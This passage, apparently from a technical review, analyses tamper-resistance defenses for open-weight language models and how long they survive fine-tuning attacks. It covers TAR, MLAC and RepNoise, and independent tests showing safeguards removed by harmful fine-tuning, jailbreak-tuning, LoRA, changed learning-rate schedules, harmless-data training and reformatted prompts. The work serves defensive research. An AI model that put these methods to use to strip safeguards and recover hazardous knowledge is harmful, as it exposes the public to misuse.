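Later work has reduced short-horizon bias by changing which steps the simulations cover. One example is work on learned optimizers, small neural networks that decide how to change each weight in place of a hand-designed rule such as Adam. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien et al., 2026) describes two common ways to choose the length of the simulated runs. One draws the length N at random with probability proportional to 1/N. The other, a curriculum, starts with short runs and gradually lengthens them.

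Both methods concentrate training on early steps because every run starts at step 0. If run lengths range from 100 to 2,000 steps and follow the 1/N rule, half of the runs end before about step 450 and only 23% reach step 1,000. The optimizer therefore spends most of its training on a stage it already handles well, while later stages, where errors accumulate and runs diverge, get little training. Allowing longer runs can cause other problems. In a curriculum that Huang and colleagues tested for comparison, a maximum of 10,000 steps was more stable and gave better results than 30,000.

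Their own method, ELO, saves the state where a run reached its lowest loss before stalling or diverging, so that a later run can resume from it. Each run lasts only 100 to 2,000 steps, but a chain of resumed runs can go much further. The longest chain reached step 5,153 with a 10% chance of resuming and step 91,221 with a 90% chance. Huang and colleagues chose 80%, which probably produced chains of tens of thousands of steps. They compute the gradients with persistent evolution strategies, in segments of 50 steps.

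Resuming so often made training unstable on its own, because the learned optimizer faced difficult late stages before it could handle early ones. To prevent this, they blended each of its updates with one from a hand-designed optimizer and rewarded it for imitating that optimizer's direction and step size. They gradually withdrew both during training.

The results carried over to much larger models and longer runs. Huang and colleagues trained their optimizers only on tiny networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images, in less than seven hours on one H100 GPU. They then used these optimizers to train image models for 50,000 steps and language models for 18,000 to 19,000. One simple optimizer design, trained the ordinary way on runs of up to 2,000 steps, led to 32.1% accuracy on a large image model, ViT-B/16. The ELO version of the same design reached 75.2%, slightly above the 74.0% of a well-tuned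 AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

Only part of that improvement came from the longer horizon. In a separate test on a small language model, imitation alone brought a large gain, and the resumed runs added another that grew as training continued. Performance also weakened with scale. The best ELO optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon, another hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was ahead at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

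These optimizers probably worked for tens of thousands of steps because their training included stages that late. They are therefore weak evidence that a 64-step simulation can produce protection lasting thousands of steps. Training a defense also takes more compute. Huang and colleagues could train the simpler optimizer on tiny networks because it has only about 2,400 weights of its own and can be applied to any model, whereas a defender has to adjust billions of starting weights that belong to one particular model.

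### One-step and multi-step adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, the developer generates these examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The inner loop is an attack on the input instead of on the weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that needs the least computation, takes one step. It shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and keeps the image within a permitted distance of the original. As *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes, the computation needed for training rises linearly with the number of attack steps, which gives developers a strong reason to simulate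 only one.

One-step training can work well for many epochs and then fail abruptly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same failure with a different one-step attack. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), a later variant of one-step training only delayed the failure, from around epoch 30 to around epoch 180.

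Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 image classifier. Within one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the model continued to resist the one-step attack used in training. Most of the fall took only 75 batches, based on checkpoints saved every 25 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse, so a developer watching only the usual training measurements would have thought the model was improving.

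The cause is gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes so flat or misleading around an input that its gradient no longer points toward a successful attack. Pan compared the direction of the one-step training attack with that of a PGD attack. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack had become useless and the model was in effect training on ordinary images. A PGD attack computes a new gradient after each small step, so it can leave the flat area and find an input that fools the model. But a few steps may not be enough: after the collapse, accuracy rose to 86% on a three-step test, although the ten-step attack had already defeated the model.

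Pan also explains why training doesn't repair the damage. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness to the ten-step attack fell by 69% to 77%. Because the training loss barely changes, its gradient barely pushes the weights back toward the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different interpretation, in which the training attack's changes act like a backdoor trigger that the model has learned to recognize.

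This failure occurred because the simulated attack was too weak. A first-order approximation cannot be the cause, because differentiating through the attack would add nothing. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere.

One simulated step can be enough if used with care. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on the same networks and kept whichever checkpoint did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, LIET, one of the best one-step methods, reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. The best version of multi-step training reached 50.5% but took 2.7 times as long. Increasing the PGD attack from 10 steps to 50 reduced LIET's accuracy only from 56.7% to 56.0%.

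Even the ten-step check was not fully reliable. ELLE, another one-step method, averaged 50.7% under the ten-step attack but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Those figures imply that one run had almost no robustness to AutoAttack, even though its ten-step result looked normal.

### Lessons for a defense against fine-tuning

Short-horizon bias may not take the same form for a defender as it does in learning-rate tuning. Wu and colleagues found a bias that makes training too slow. Slow training would help a defender, but the attacker chooses the learning rate. The defender's version of the bias also doesn't require noise. In the earlier quadratic example, a 64-step simulation concentrated on directions where harmful loss lasts for about 64 steps, even though every gradient was exact, so the large batches that Wu and colleagues suggest as a possible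 remedy would not remove the bias.

A late failure is also worse for a defense, which aims to slow training, than for a learned optimizer, which aims to speed it up. If a learned optimizer stalls at step 10,000, its user keeps the progress and can switch to Adam. If a defense fails after 10,000 steps, the attacker can still recover everything and has only needed more compute to do it. The attacker can also search for settings that work. Huang and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimizer to compare them fairly, and an attacker could do the same to find the rate at which a defense is weakest.

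Adversarial training on inputs limits how far the attacker can move. In Pan's experiments, each pixel could change by at most 8/255 in either direction, so an attacker taking steps of 2/255 could cross the entire range in eight steps. This helps explain why going from 10 steps to 50 made so little difference. An attacker fine-tuning a downloaded model has no such limit and can keep moving the weights away from their starting point, so there is no reason to expect additional steps to stop mattering after ten or even a thousand.

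Resumed runs look like the most useful idea to borrow. A defender could save the attacked weights at step 64 and continue the attack from there in the next outer step, reaching step 640 after ten outer steps while running only 64 attack steps at a time. With a first-order approximation, the defender could still apply the resulting gradient directly to the starting weights. However, the starting weights would have changed since the attack began, so a real attacker could no longer reach the saved state from them. Huang and colleagues limit their buffer to a single state partly to avoid stale ones, and PATCHER's protection weakened when it reused an attack for too long. An exact metagradient would be even harder to compute, because it would have to go back through every earlier segment to step 0.

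Testing the model against longer attacks during training is simpler. *Fast is better than free* partly rescued collapsing models by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopping training when it fell. A defender with TAR's budget of 750 outer steps could run a 1,000-step test attack after every 50 of them, adding 15,000 attacker steps, about a third of the 48,000 in the simulations. The defender could then release the checkpoint that resisted best instead of the last one. The test attack would have to differ from the simulated one in more than length, since ELLE's failed run passed a test ten times as long as its training attack.

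## How long protection outlasts the simulated attack

A defender can test how far protection extends past the simulation by attacking the finished model for more than K steps, or by training several models with different values of K and comparing them. Henderson and colleagues did both for MLAC, and Tamirisa and colleagues did both for TAR.

### MLAC on a very small model

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4.4 million weights, using professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They wanted a model that could still identify professions but that an attacker could not easily train to identify gender. The pronouns in the original biographies revealed gender, and even a network with random weights learned to identify it with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The researchers therefore replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", so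 that pretraining would give the attacker an advantage that the defense could try to remove.

The defense ran for 50,000 outer steps. Its simulated attacker learned its own learning rate and final layer during training, which made it stronger than an attacker with fixed settings. Gender identification was a binary task in this data, so a defender who maximizes the attacker's loss may end up with a model that reliably gives the wrong answer, which the attacker only has to reverse. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues applied the best possible rescaling to the simulated attacker's outputs before measuring its loss. This improved the blocking modestly.

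Each test attacker then received a limited number of labeled biographies and 50 fine-tuning trials. An automatic search chose the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. It picked the best trial using the same data that produced the final score, which favors the attacker. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

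When MLAC simulated 16 steps of the attack, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialized network with the same training, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps. With no simulated steps, the defense made no apparent difference. That version trains a layer to detect gender and reverses the layer's gradient to remove gender information from the model's features at release, but it does not simulate further training. The comparison of 0, 4 and 16 simulated steps is good evidence that simulating the attack mattered in this setting. The defended model also kept its ability to identify professions. After fine-tuning on that task, it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but the comparison was not fair because MLAC had trained on the task directly.

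These results are weak evidence about large language models. BERT-tiny is about 1,800 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model in the TAR experiments, and it learned far less in pretraining that an attacker could build on. The blocked task was a single yes-or-no judgment, whereas hazardous knowledge consists of many connected facts and skills. If a large model loses some of these, fine-tuning can rebuild them from the ones that remain.

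The experiment also provides only limited evidence about endurance. Henderson and colleagues distinguish between the data and the computation an attacker needs, and they tested only whether the defense increases the data needed. They left how much a defense slows training to later work. Their attackers had few examples, so 1,000 steps meant repeating the same small set many times. The result shows that pretraining gave such attackers almost no advantage. An attacker with plenty of data might still succeed, because even a random network can learn the task from enough examples.

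The small scale also made this much training feasible. By the earlier estimate of 12 bytes per weight, one attacker state for BERT-tiny takes about 53 MB, so all 16 states fit in less than a gigabyte. The 50,000 outer steps add up to 800,000 simulated attacker steps, about 17 times as many as TAR ran on its much larger model. Henderson and colleagues call the setting constrained and leave larger models, related datasets and stronger attackers to future work.

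### TAR's main result and its cost

Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted MLAC and the image-model defense SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared them with TAR. For biosecurity, they ran 26 attacks with different data, optimizers, learning rates and other settings. The attacks lasted 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing scores 25%.

| Defense | MMLU before attack | WMDP biosecurity before attack | WMDP biosecurity after attack, average |
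|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

After an average attack, the TAR model's accuracy above chance was about 22% of the undefended model's, compared with 56% for the model defended with the adapted MLAC. This is some evidence that the BERT-tiny result does not carry over to large models, but it is not strong, because a competing method's developers adapted MLAC. The original MLAC diverged under many settings, and they had to cap the loss to make it usable.

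SOPHON has the lowest score after attack in the table, but the model also does little better than guessing on ordinary questions, so it is useless to attackers and ordinary users alike. The scores after attack are therefore best read alongside the scores on ordinary questions.

TAR has the same problem in a milder form. Its MMLU score fell by 12.6 points, about 30% of the original model's accuracy above chance. The drop was smaller in cybersecurity, where MMLU fell from 68.2% to 60.7% and the attacked model averaged 28.6% on the hazardous questions. A developer can recover some ability by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that reducing this weight from 4 to 1 raised MMLU from 54.9% to 62.5% but also raised the average biosecurity score after attack from 31.3% to 40.8%.

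Honest users could recover some of the loss too. In the same version, 800 steps of fine-tuning on economics raised the biosecurity-restricted model's accuracy in that subject from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its score on hazardous questions stayed at 24.0%. The learning rate was a tenth of that used in most of the attacks, so this only mildly tests whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safeguard by accident.

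Refusals were much harder to protect than knowledge. The simulated attacks again lasted 64 steps, and by the end of the defender's training they had almost no effect on the model's preference for refusing. The five test attacks each made ten passes over 541 harmful conversations, which took about 170 steps for four of them and 340 for the other. Afterwards, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The defense therefore gave little protection even though four of the test attacks were less than three times as long as the simulated ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated and test attacks processed a similar number of examples (4,096 and 5,410, counting repeats). The test attacks also used different data, which may have mattered more.

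### Simulating 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps on biosecurity text that was not used to train the defense. In each case, the attacker's loss plateaued and then dropped. The plateau tended to be higher and last longer with more inner steps. They concluded that TAR benefits from as many inner steps as possible, but chose 64 to limit computing time.

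This is the most direct evidence on how the horizon affects protection in a large language model. The quadratic model from earlier predicts the same trend, because a longer simulation shifts the defender's effort towards directions where harmful loss fades more slowly. The trend also agrees with the MLAC comparison, which Tamirisa and colleagues cite in support.

But increasing the horizon from K = 8 to K = 64 also increases the number of gradients from two to 16, because the attack is scored at every fourth step. If each version had the same number of outer steps, the K = 64 version also used eight times as much attacker computation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more training against attacks in general. A comparison at equal attacker computation would give the K = 8 version eight times as many outer steps.

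The plateaus are also measured in the attacker's loss, not in accuracy on WMDP. Tamirisa and colleagues note that the hazardous knowledge often, but not always, returns when the loss falls into the range where they would expect recovery. A plateau's length therefore only approximates how long the protection lasts.

Another TAR experiment suggests that the kind of attack simulated can matter as much as its length. Early versions of TAR failed against a two-phase attack that combined harmful training with ordinary training. The defender then added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations, without making them any longer. The biosecurity score after a 1,000-step attack of the same kind fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks in that version of the paper fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

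### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Most of its 28 biosecurity attacks lasted 1,000 steps, and two lasted 5,000. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after step 200. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The same attack on a model with LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, brought the loss into the recovery range in under 20 steps.

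Tamirisa and colleagues later found a fault in their data-loading code. The test attacks went through their examples only in orders already used to train the defense. The order of the examples helps determine the attacker's path through the weights, so a test attack that repeats an order from training may follow much the same path as a simulated one. The defense could have learned to block that path without blocking others.

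After they corrected the fault, protection was consistent up to about 500 steps and variable by 1,000, so the final version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar assessment that the best defenses withstand several hundred steps in outside testing, although papers on defenses often report thousands or tens of thousands.

The average scores understate the change. The biosecurity average after attack rose only from 31.3% to 35.2%, but the later figure comes from attacks that were mostly half as long. The K comparison also dates from the first version, so the ordering of its four curves is more reliable evidence than the length of any one plateau.

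### Why the horizon ratios are not comparable

These experiments give the following horizon ratios:

| Defense | Simulated steps (K) | Longest attack withstood | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC, gender identification | 16 | up to 1,000 | about 62 |
| TAR, biosecurity, first version | 64 | 5,000 | about 78 |
| TAR, biosecurity, corrected | 64 | about 500 | about 8 |

The correction reduced TAR's ratio by a factor of ten without changing K. If some models resist an attack for 1,000 steps, their ratio is about 16, but a developer can't know in advance whether a particular attack will take that long.

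MLAC's figure for how far protection extends past the simulated attack is eight times TAR's, but the two figures measure different things. For MLAC, 1,000 steps was the longest attack the attacker's search could choose. The search spread 50 trials over several settings, so only some of the attacks would have been long. It would probably have found long attacks if they had worked much better, but nobody measured how many steps it takes to break the protection.

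The standards for success differ as well. MLAC succeeds if the attacker does no better than when starting from a random network, which can still learn something. TAR aims to keep the model near random guessing, and its ratio of 8 depends on treating an average of 35.2% as protection. If the limit were 30%, TAR's average at 500 steps would exceed it, and the ratio would be lower.

MLAC's 16 steps may also have accomplished more than TAR's 64. MLAC's simulated attacker tuned its learning rate to do as much damage as possible, and on a small model with a simple task, 16 well-chosen steps might nearly complete the attack. Training for longer would then add little. TAR's attackers used preset learning rates on a much harder task, so they were probably still far from finishing at step 64. The two defenses also differ in model size, loss, gradient computation and number of outer steps, and no experiment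 separates these causes.

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of an attack's length because batch sizes differ. Most of the attacks in the first version of TAR used 64 examples per step, and at that batch size, 500 steps cover 32,000 examples. Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks of 3,375 steps with eight examples each, which is almost seven times as many steps but slightly fewer examples, at 27,000. For this reason, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists both the number of steps and the steps multiplied by the batch size when it compares the longest attacks in earlier work on tamper resistance. It warns that the comparison is still rough because models, data and text length also differ. Its figures are for the full length of each attack, which in some cases was much longer than the attacker needed.

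### Extending the simulation beyond 64 steps

The ratio of 8 at K = 64 may not hold at larger K. Suppose a developer wants protection that lasts 10,000 steps. If protection grows in proportion to K, the simulation needs 1,280 steps, 20 times as many as TAR's. If each additional simulated step adds only one step of protection, it needs about 9,560, or 149 times as many. If protection levels off, no simulation may be long enough. The measurements cover one attack and four values of K that span a factor of eight, so they are poor evidence for which of these would happen so far outside the measured range.

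The quadratic model suggests that the duration of protection grows in proportion to K, since doubling K roughly halves the curvature of the directions the defender adjusts most, but the model is not a good guide to K = 1,000 because it fails to explain the result at K = 64. It predicts that, in the direction TAR's first-order gradient favors most at K = 64, only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the harmful loss would remain after 500 steps. TAR's protection lasted longer than that suggests, perhaps because the training found a plateau, which a quadratic loss does not have.

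Gains may also shrink as simulations get longer. By the earlier error bound, simulating the full length of the real attack removes only about half of the error in a first-order gradient, and longer windows sometimes gave worse training signals in other forms of meta-learning. Tamirisa and colleagues' view that more inner steps are better is therefore well supported from 8 to 64 steps but is a conjecture beyond that.

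PATCHER simulates 300 steps, nearly five times as many as TAR. But it also reuses each attack and computes the defender's loss differently, so its results do not show how a longer simulation alone would affect TAR. Measuring that effect would require training models that differ only in the number of simulated steps, K (64, 128, 256 and so on), and attacking each until its protection fails.

Such a test would fit in memory, because TAR's memory use stays about the same as K grows and only the running time increases. With 750 outer steps, K = 256 would take 192,000 attacker steps, four times TAR's total. This is expensive but feasible for an 8-billion-parameter model, which TAR's developers could train on eight GPUs.

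### Longer attacks on one-step defenses

Zloczower and colleagues instead kept the defenses fixed and extended the attack. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness (from 0 to 1) and general ability at 21 checkpoints. Only two of the defenses, the one-step methods Booster and CTRAP, simulate an attack. They did not test TAR or MLAC.

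In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the choice of defense made almost no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

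A one-step simulation has little chance of preventing this, as a derivation in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes clear. If the simulated attacker takes one step of a small fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss L_h fastest, the loss falls by approximately

ρ‖∇L_h(θ)‖

Minimizing this drop flattens the loss at the released weights. The expression doesn't depend on the slope farther along the attacker's path, so the flat region may be small. TAR's 64-step simulation does sample the slope farther out, so the failure of one-step defenses doesn't establish how TAR would do under the same test.

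Some of the attacks also damaged the model. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy general ability. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness on the CTRAP-defended Zephyr-7B model rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy on general questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the attacked model was less capable but still useful. The clearest exception to the overall pattern was VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights and simulates no attack. It kept harmfulness on Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. However, it had reduced general accuracy from 66.4% to 42.5% before any attack, and Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it would survive a longer attack.

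Each of their runs followed a learning-rate schedule designed for all 3,375 steps, with the rate rising gradually over the first 337. A model that still looks safe at step 300 has therefore trained mostly at reduced learning rates, whereas an attacker planning a 300-step run would use a schedule suited to that length. Measuring a horizon ratio properly requires a separate attack for each length, with its own schedule, instead of checkpoints from one long attack.

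## Independent tests and unfamiliar attacks

A safeguard trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps can fail against a real attack of 1,000 steps because the real attack is longer, or because it uses different data, a different learning rate or a different training method. Developers can prepare for longer attacks by simulating more steps, but to prepare for unfamiliar attacks they have to anticipate and simulate more kinds of attack. Several tests help separate the two causes by comparing attacks of the same length that differ in some other way.

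### Repeating the developers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two defenses, TAR and RepNoise, on models that the defenses' developers had released. The TAR models were two successive versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with restricted biosecurity knowledge, and the RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise at every layer, without simulating an attack. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

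Qi and colleagues first reran the developers' own attacks with the original code and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

Independent tests of TAR repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps. According to the original TAR paper, two of these had failed completely, and the third had raised the model's WMDP biosecurity score to about 45%. The new results varied widely and their range included the original ones, but for each attack, the most successful of five runs raised the score above 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. At two of the three learning rates tested against RepNoise, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

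An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If an attack worked only one time in five, an attacker who tried it ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps costs tens of dollars, so ten attempts would cost hundreds of dollars.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this variation after correcting their data loader. In their own five repeats, the attacker's loss varied only after 500 steps, which suggests that attack length explains much of the variation.

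The corrected TAR results average three runs of each attack, which can hide a successful attack. Three runs that scored 25%, 25% and 61% would average 37%, even though one of them had recovered most of the knowledge.

### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues then changed the attacks slightly but stayed within the developers' threat model. The attacker still only fine-tuned the model.

One change was to replace the developers' custom code with a widely used training program. The attacks became more reliable against both defenses, and RepNoise no longer gave any clear protection. Qi and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of the test questions in the original RepNoise evaluation appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. When they repeated the test with separate sets of questions, the defended and undefended models were still about equally harmful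 after the attack.

Changing only the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR work consistently. The old and new attacks had the same number of steps and needed about the same amount of computation, so length can't explain the difference.

The attacker's loss curves suggest why the schedule mattered. In two of the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and damaged the model. With the new schedule, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. TAR's protection may therefore have depended partly on making the start of the attack unstable.

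This fits how Tamirisa and colleagues trained the defense. Their simulated biosecurity attacks differed in data and used two learning rates, but all used the same optimizer, schedule and batch size, and trained every weight. The outer loop could lower its loss by exploiting anything these attacks had in common. A longer simulation with the same schedule would not have prevented this.

Qi and colleagues measured WMDP accuracy after 1,000 steps, so their scores do not show whether the new attack broke the safeguard within the 500 steps for which TAR resisted the original attacks.

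### Recovery from harmless data

Some successful attacks used no harmful data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on ordinary text that the defense was supposed to leave unaffected, and the model recovered much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. This attack took about three times as much computation as their other attacks on TAR. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

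They argue that if a defense had removed the knowledge, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. Both defenses seem instead to have made the knowledge harder to reach. But harmless training does not always undo the safeguard. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated their economics fine-tuning on the corrected model, its score on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Qi and colleagues extracted some restricted knowledge from the first version of the TAR model without any further training. The model scored about as well as random guessing on the standard WMDP test, but above 45% when they presented the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which contained a significant amount of material from the restricted domain. They cleaned the data and trained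 a second version, which scored near the 25% expected from guessing in both formats.

The second version had more trouble with harmless biology. Asked to define enzymes, for example, it produced a string of unrelated words and symbols. Qi and colleagues also found much larger losses of ordinary ability than MMLU had shown:

| Test | Undefended model | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
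| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |

On these tests the model often wrote nonsense. MMLU is less likely to reveal this problem because the tester only compares the probabilities the model gives to four answer letters. The share of general harmful requests that the model complied with also rose, from 22.2% to 32.2% on a test called SORRY-Bench. A defender who measures only the restricted subject and MMLU could miss both problems.

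### Attacks of equal length but different kinds

The corrected TAR results separate attack length from unfamiliarity more directly, because all 26 biosecurity attacks lasted 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the class of methods that includes LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. Attack length cannot explain either result, since the safeguard withstood most of the other attacks, which were equally long.

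A defense's horizon ratio therefore depends on the attack. TAR's ratio of about 8 applies to attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and the ratio is lower for some unfamiliar attacks. Nobody has measured how many steps of those attacks the safeguard withstands.

The average score of 35.2% can also mislead, because the worst result matters more than the average for a security claim. The same average would result if every attack recovered a little knowledge or if about six of the 26 attacks recovered everything and the rest recovered nothing. Qi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the first version of the TAR paper. Of its 28 attacks, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA. Both LoRA attacks broke the safeguard but had little effect on the average.

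The corrected results also update the comparison between TAR models trained with and without simulations of the two-stage attack, which combines harmful and ordinary training. The table shows biosecurity accuracy after 500-step test attacks.

| Two-stage attack in the simulations | All 26 test attacks, average | Two-stage test attacks, average |
|---|---|---|
| No | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Yes | 35.2% | 29.7% |

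Including this attack type in the simulation removed about 86% of the above-chance accuracy that two-stage attacks had recovered. The two-stage test attacks arranged their stages differently from the simulated ones, so the protection extended at least to a closely related variant.

Adding simulated two-stage attacks also helped against other attacks. Two of the 26 test attacks were two-stage, and the other 24 averaged about 43.8% without the added simulation and 35.7% with it. Simulating a new kind of attack can therefore improve protection against other kinds too, perhaps because it prevents the defense from relying on a narrow feature of the attacks simulated before.

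Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. The experiment supports part of that view, because it shows that training can work well against a known weakness even without a longer simulation. But they knew to add this attack because it had broken earlier versions of the defense. If an attacker discovers a new weakness after release, it is too late to include that attack in the simulations.

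### Claimed and confirmed step counts

Developers usually test their own defenses, and outside researchers have often gotten less favorable results. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often claimed that their defenses withstood thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps, while outside researchers confirmed only several hundred.

The gap is a factor of ten or more, as it was for TAR. For a defense with K = 64, several hundred steps give a horizon ratio in the single digits, while 10,000 steps would give a ratio of 156.

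The review's comparison covers different models, attacks and standards of success, so it is a rough summary of the field, not a measured rate of exaggeration. There is still reason to expect a gap in this direction, because a developer can report the longest attack that a defense withstood, while an outside tester looks for the easiest attack that breaks it. An attacker's aim is closer to the tester's, so a developer deciding how many steps to simulate should start from the independently confirmed numbers.

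### Searching for the strongest attack

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tests 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against the same nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, harmful data in another language, harmless data, or, in jailbreak-tuning, data that teaches the model to comply when a request contains a particular phrase or framing. The ninth attack manipulates the model's internal representations while it runs.

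For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues automatically searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their one-tenth limit on MMLU-Pro accuracy loss. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective kind, and one form of it produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models.

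The five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' developers. The undefended model reached 0.88 under its most damaging attack. TAR did best of the five, at about 0.76. CRL, which trains the model to group its representations of harmful requests together, reached 0.87. It did better against harmless fine-tuning, where it averaged 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The other three, ReFAT, RR and LAT, offered no clear protection.

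TAR's lead came with a large loss of capability. Before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, still far below the others. Less capable models also tend to get lower harmfulness scores, because their harmful answers are less specific and convincing. This can't explain all of TAR's advantage, however, because TAR also refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

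TamperBench tests refusals, but the released TAR model appears to be the one that Tamirisa and colleagues trained to restrict biosecurity knowledge. Hossain and colleagues compare its loss of ability with the published figures for that model. The result therefore probably tests whether the protection carries over to a different purpose, and is weaker evidence of how well TAR protects what it was trained to protect.

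Hossain and colleagues became more negative about the defenses as their work developed. In their February 2026 abstract, they named CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defense. In the later, extended version, they concluded that current defenses largely fail when the attacker searches for good settings.

That version adds a second experiment, in which the researchers themselves applied seven defenses to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, which simulates a single attack step, the result stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These tests used each defense's published settings, which may not suit a different model.

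To check this, Hossain and colleagues searched for better defense settings, using a weaker attack that lasted at most 64 steps and included very little harmful data. In some cases, the new settings reduced harmfulness after this weaker attack, from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B defended with Booster and from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with a version of TAR. But under the full-strength attack, every defended model still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

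The full-strength attack could run for up to 1,024 steps and used far more harmful data, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. It does show that a defense's success against a short, weak attack is little evidence that it will withstand a strong one, even if the defense was carefully tuned.

### Scoring the whole attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack, which leaves out how long the protection lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that covers the entire attack. Let S(t) be the model's error rate on WMDP biosecurity questions after t attack steps, and let C(t) be its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. For an attack of T steps, the tamper resistance integral is

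TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

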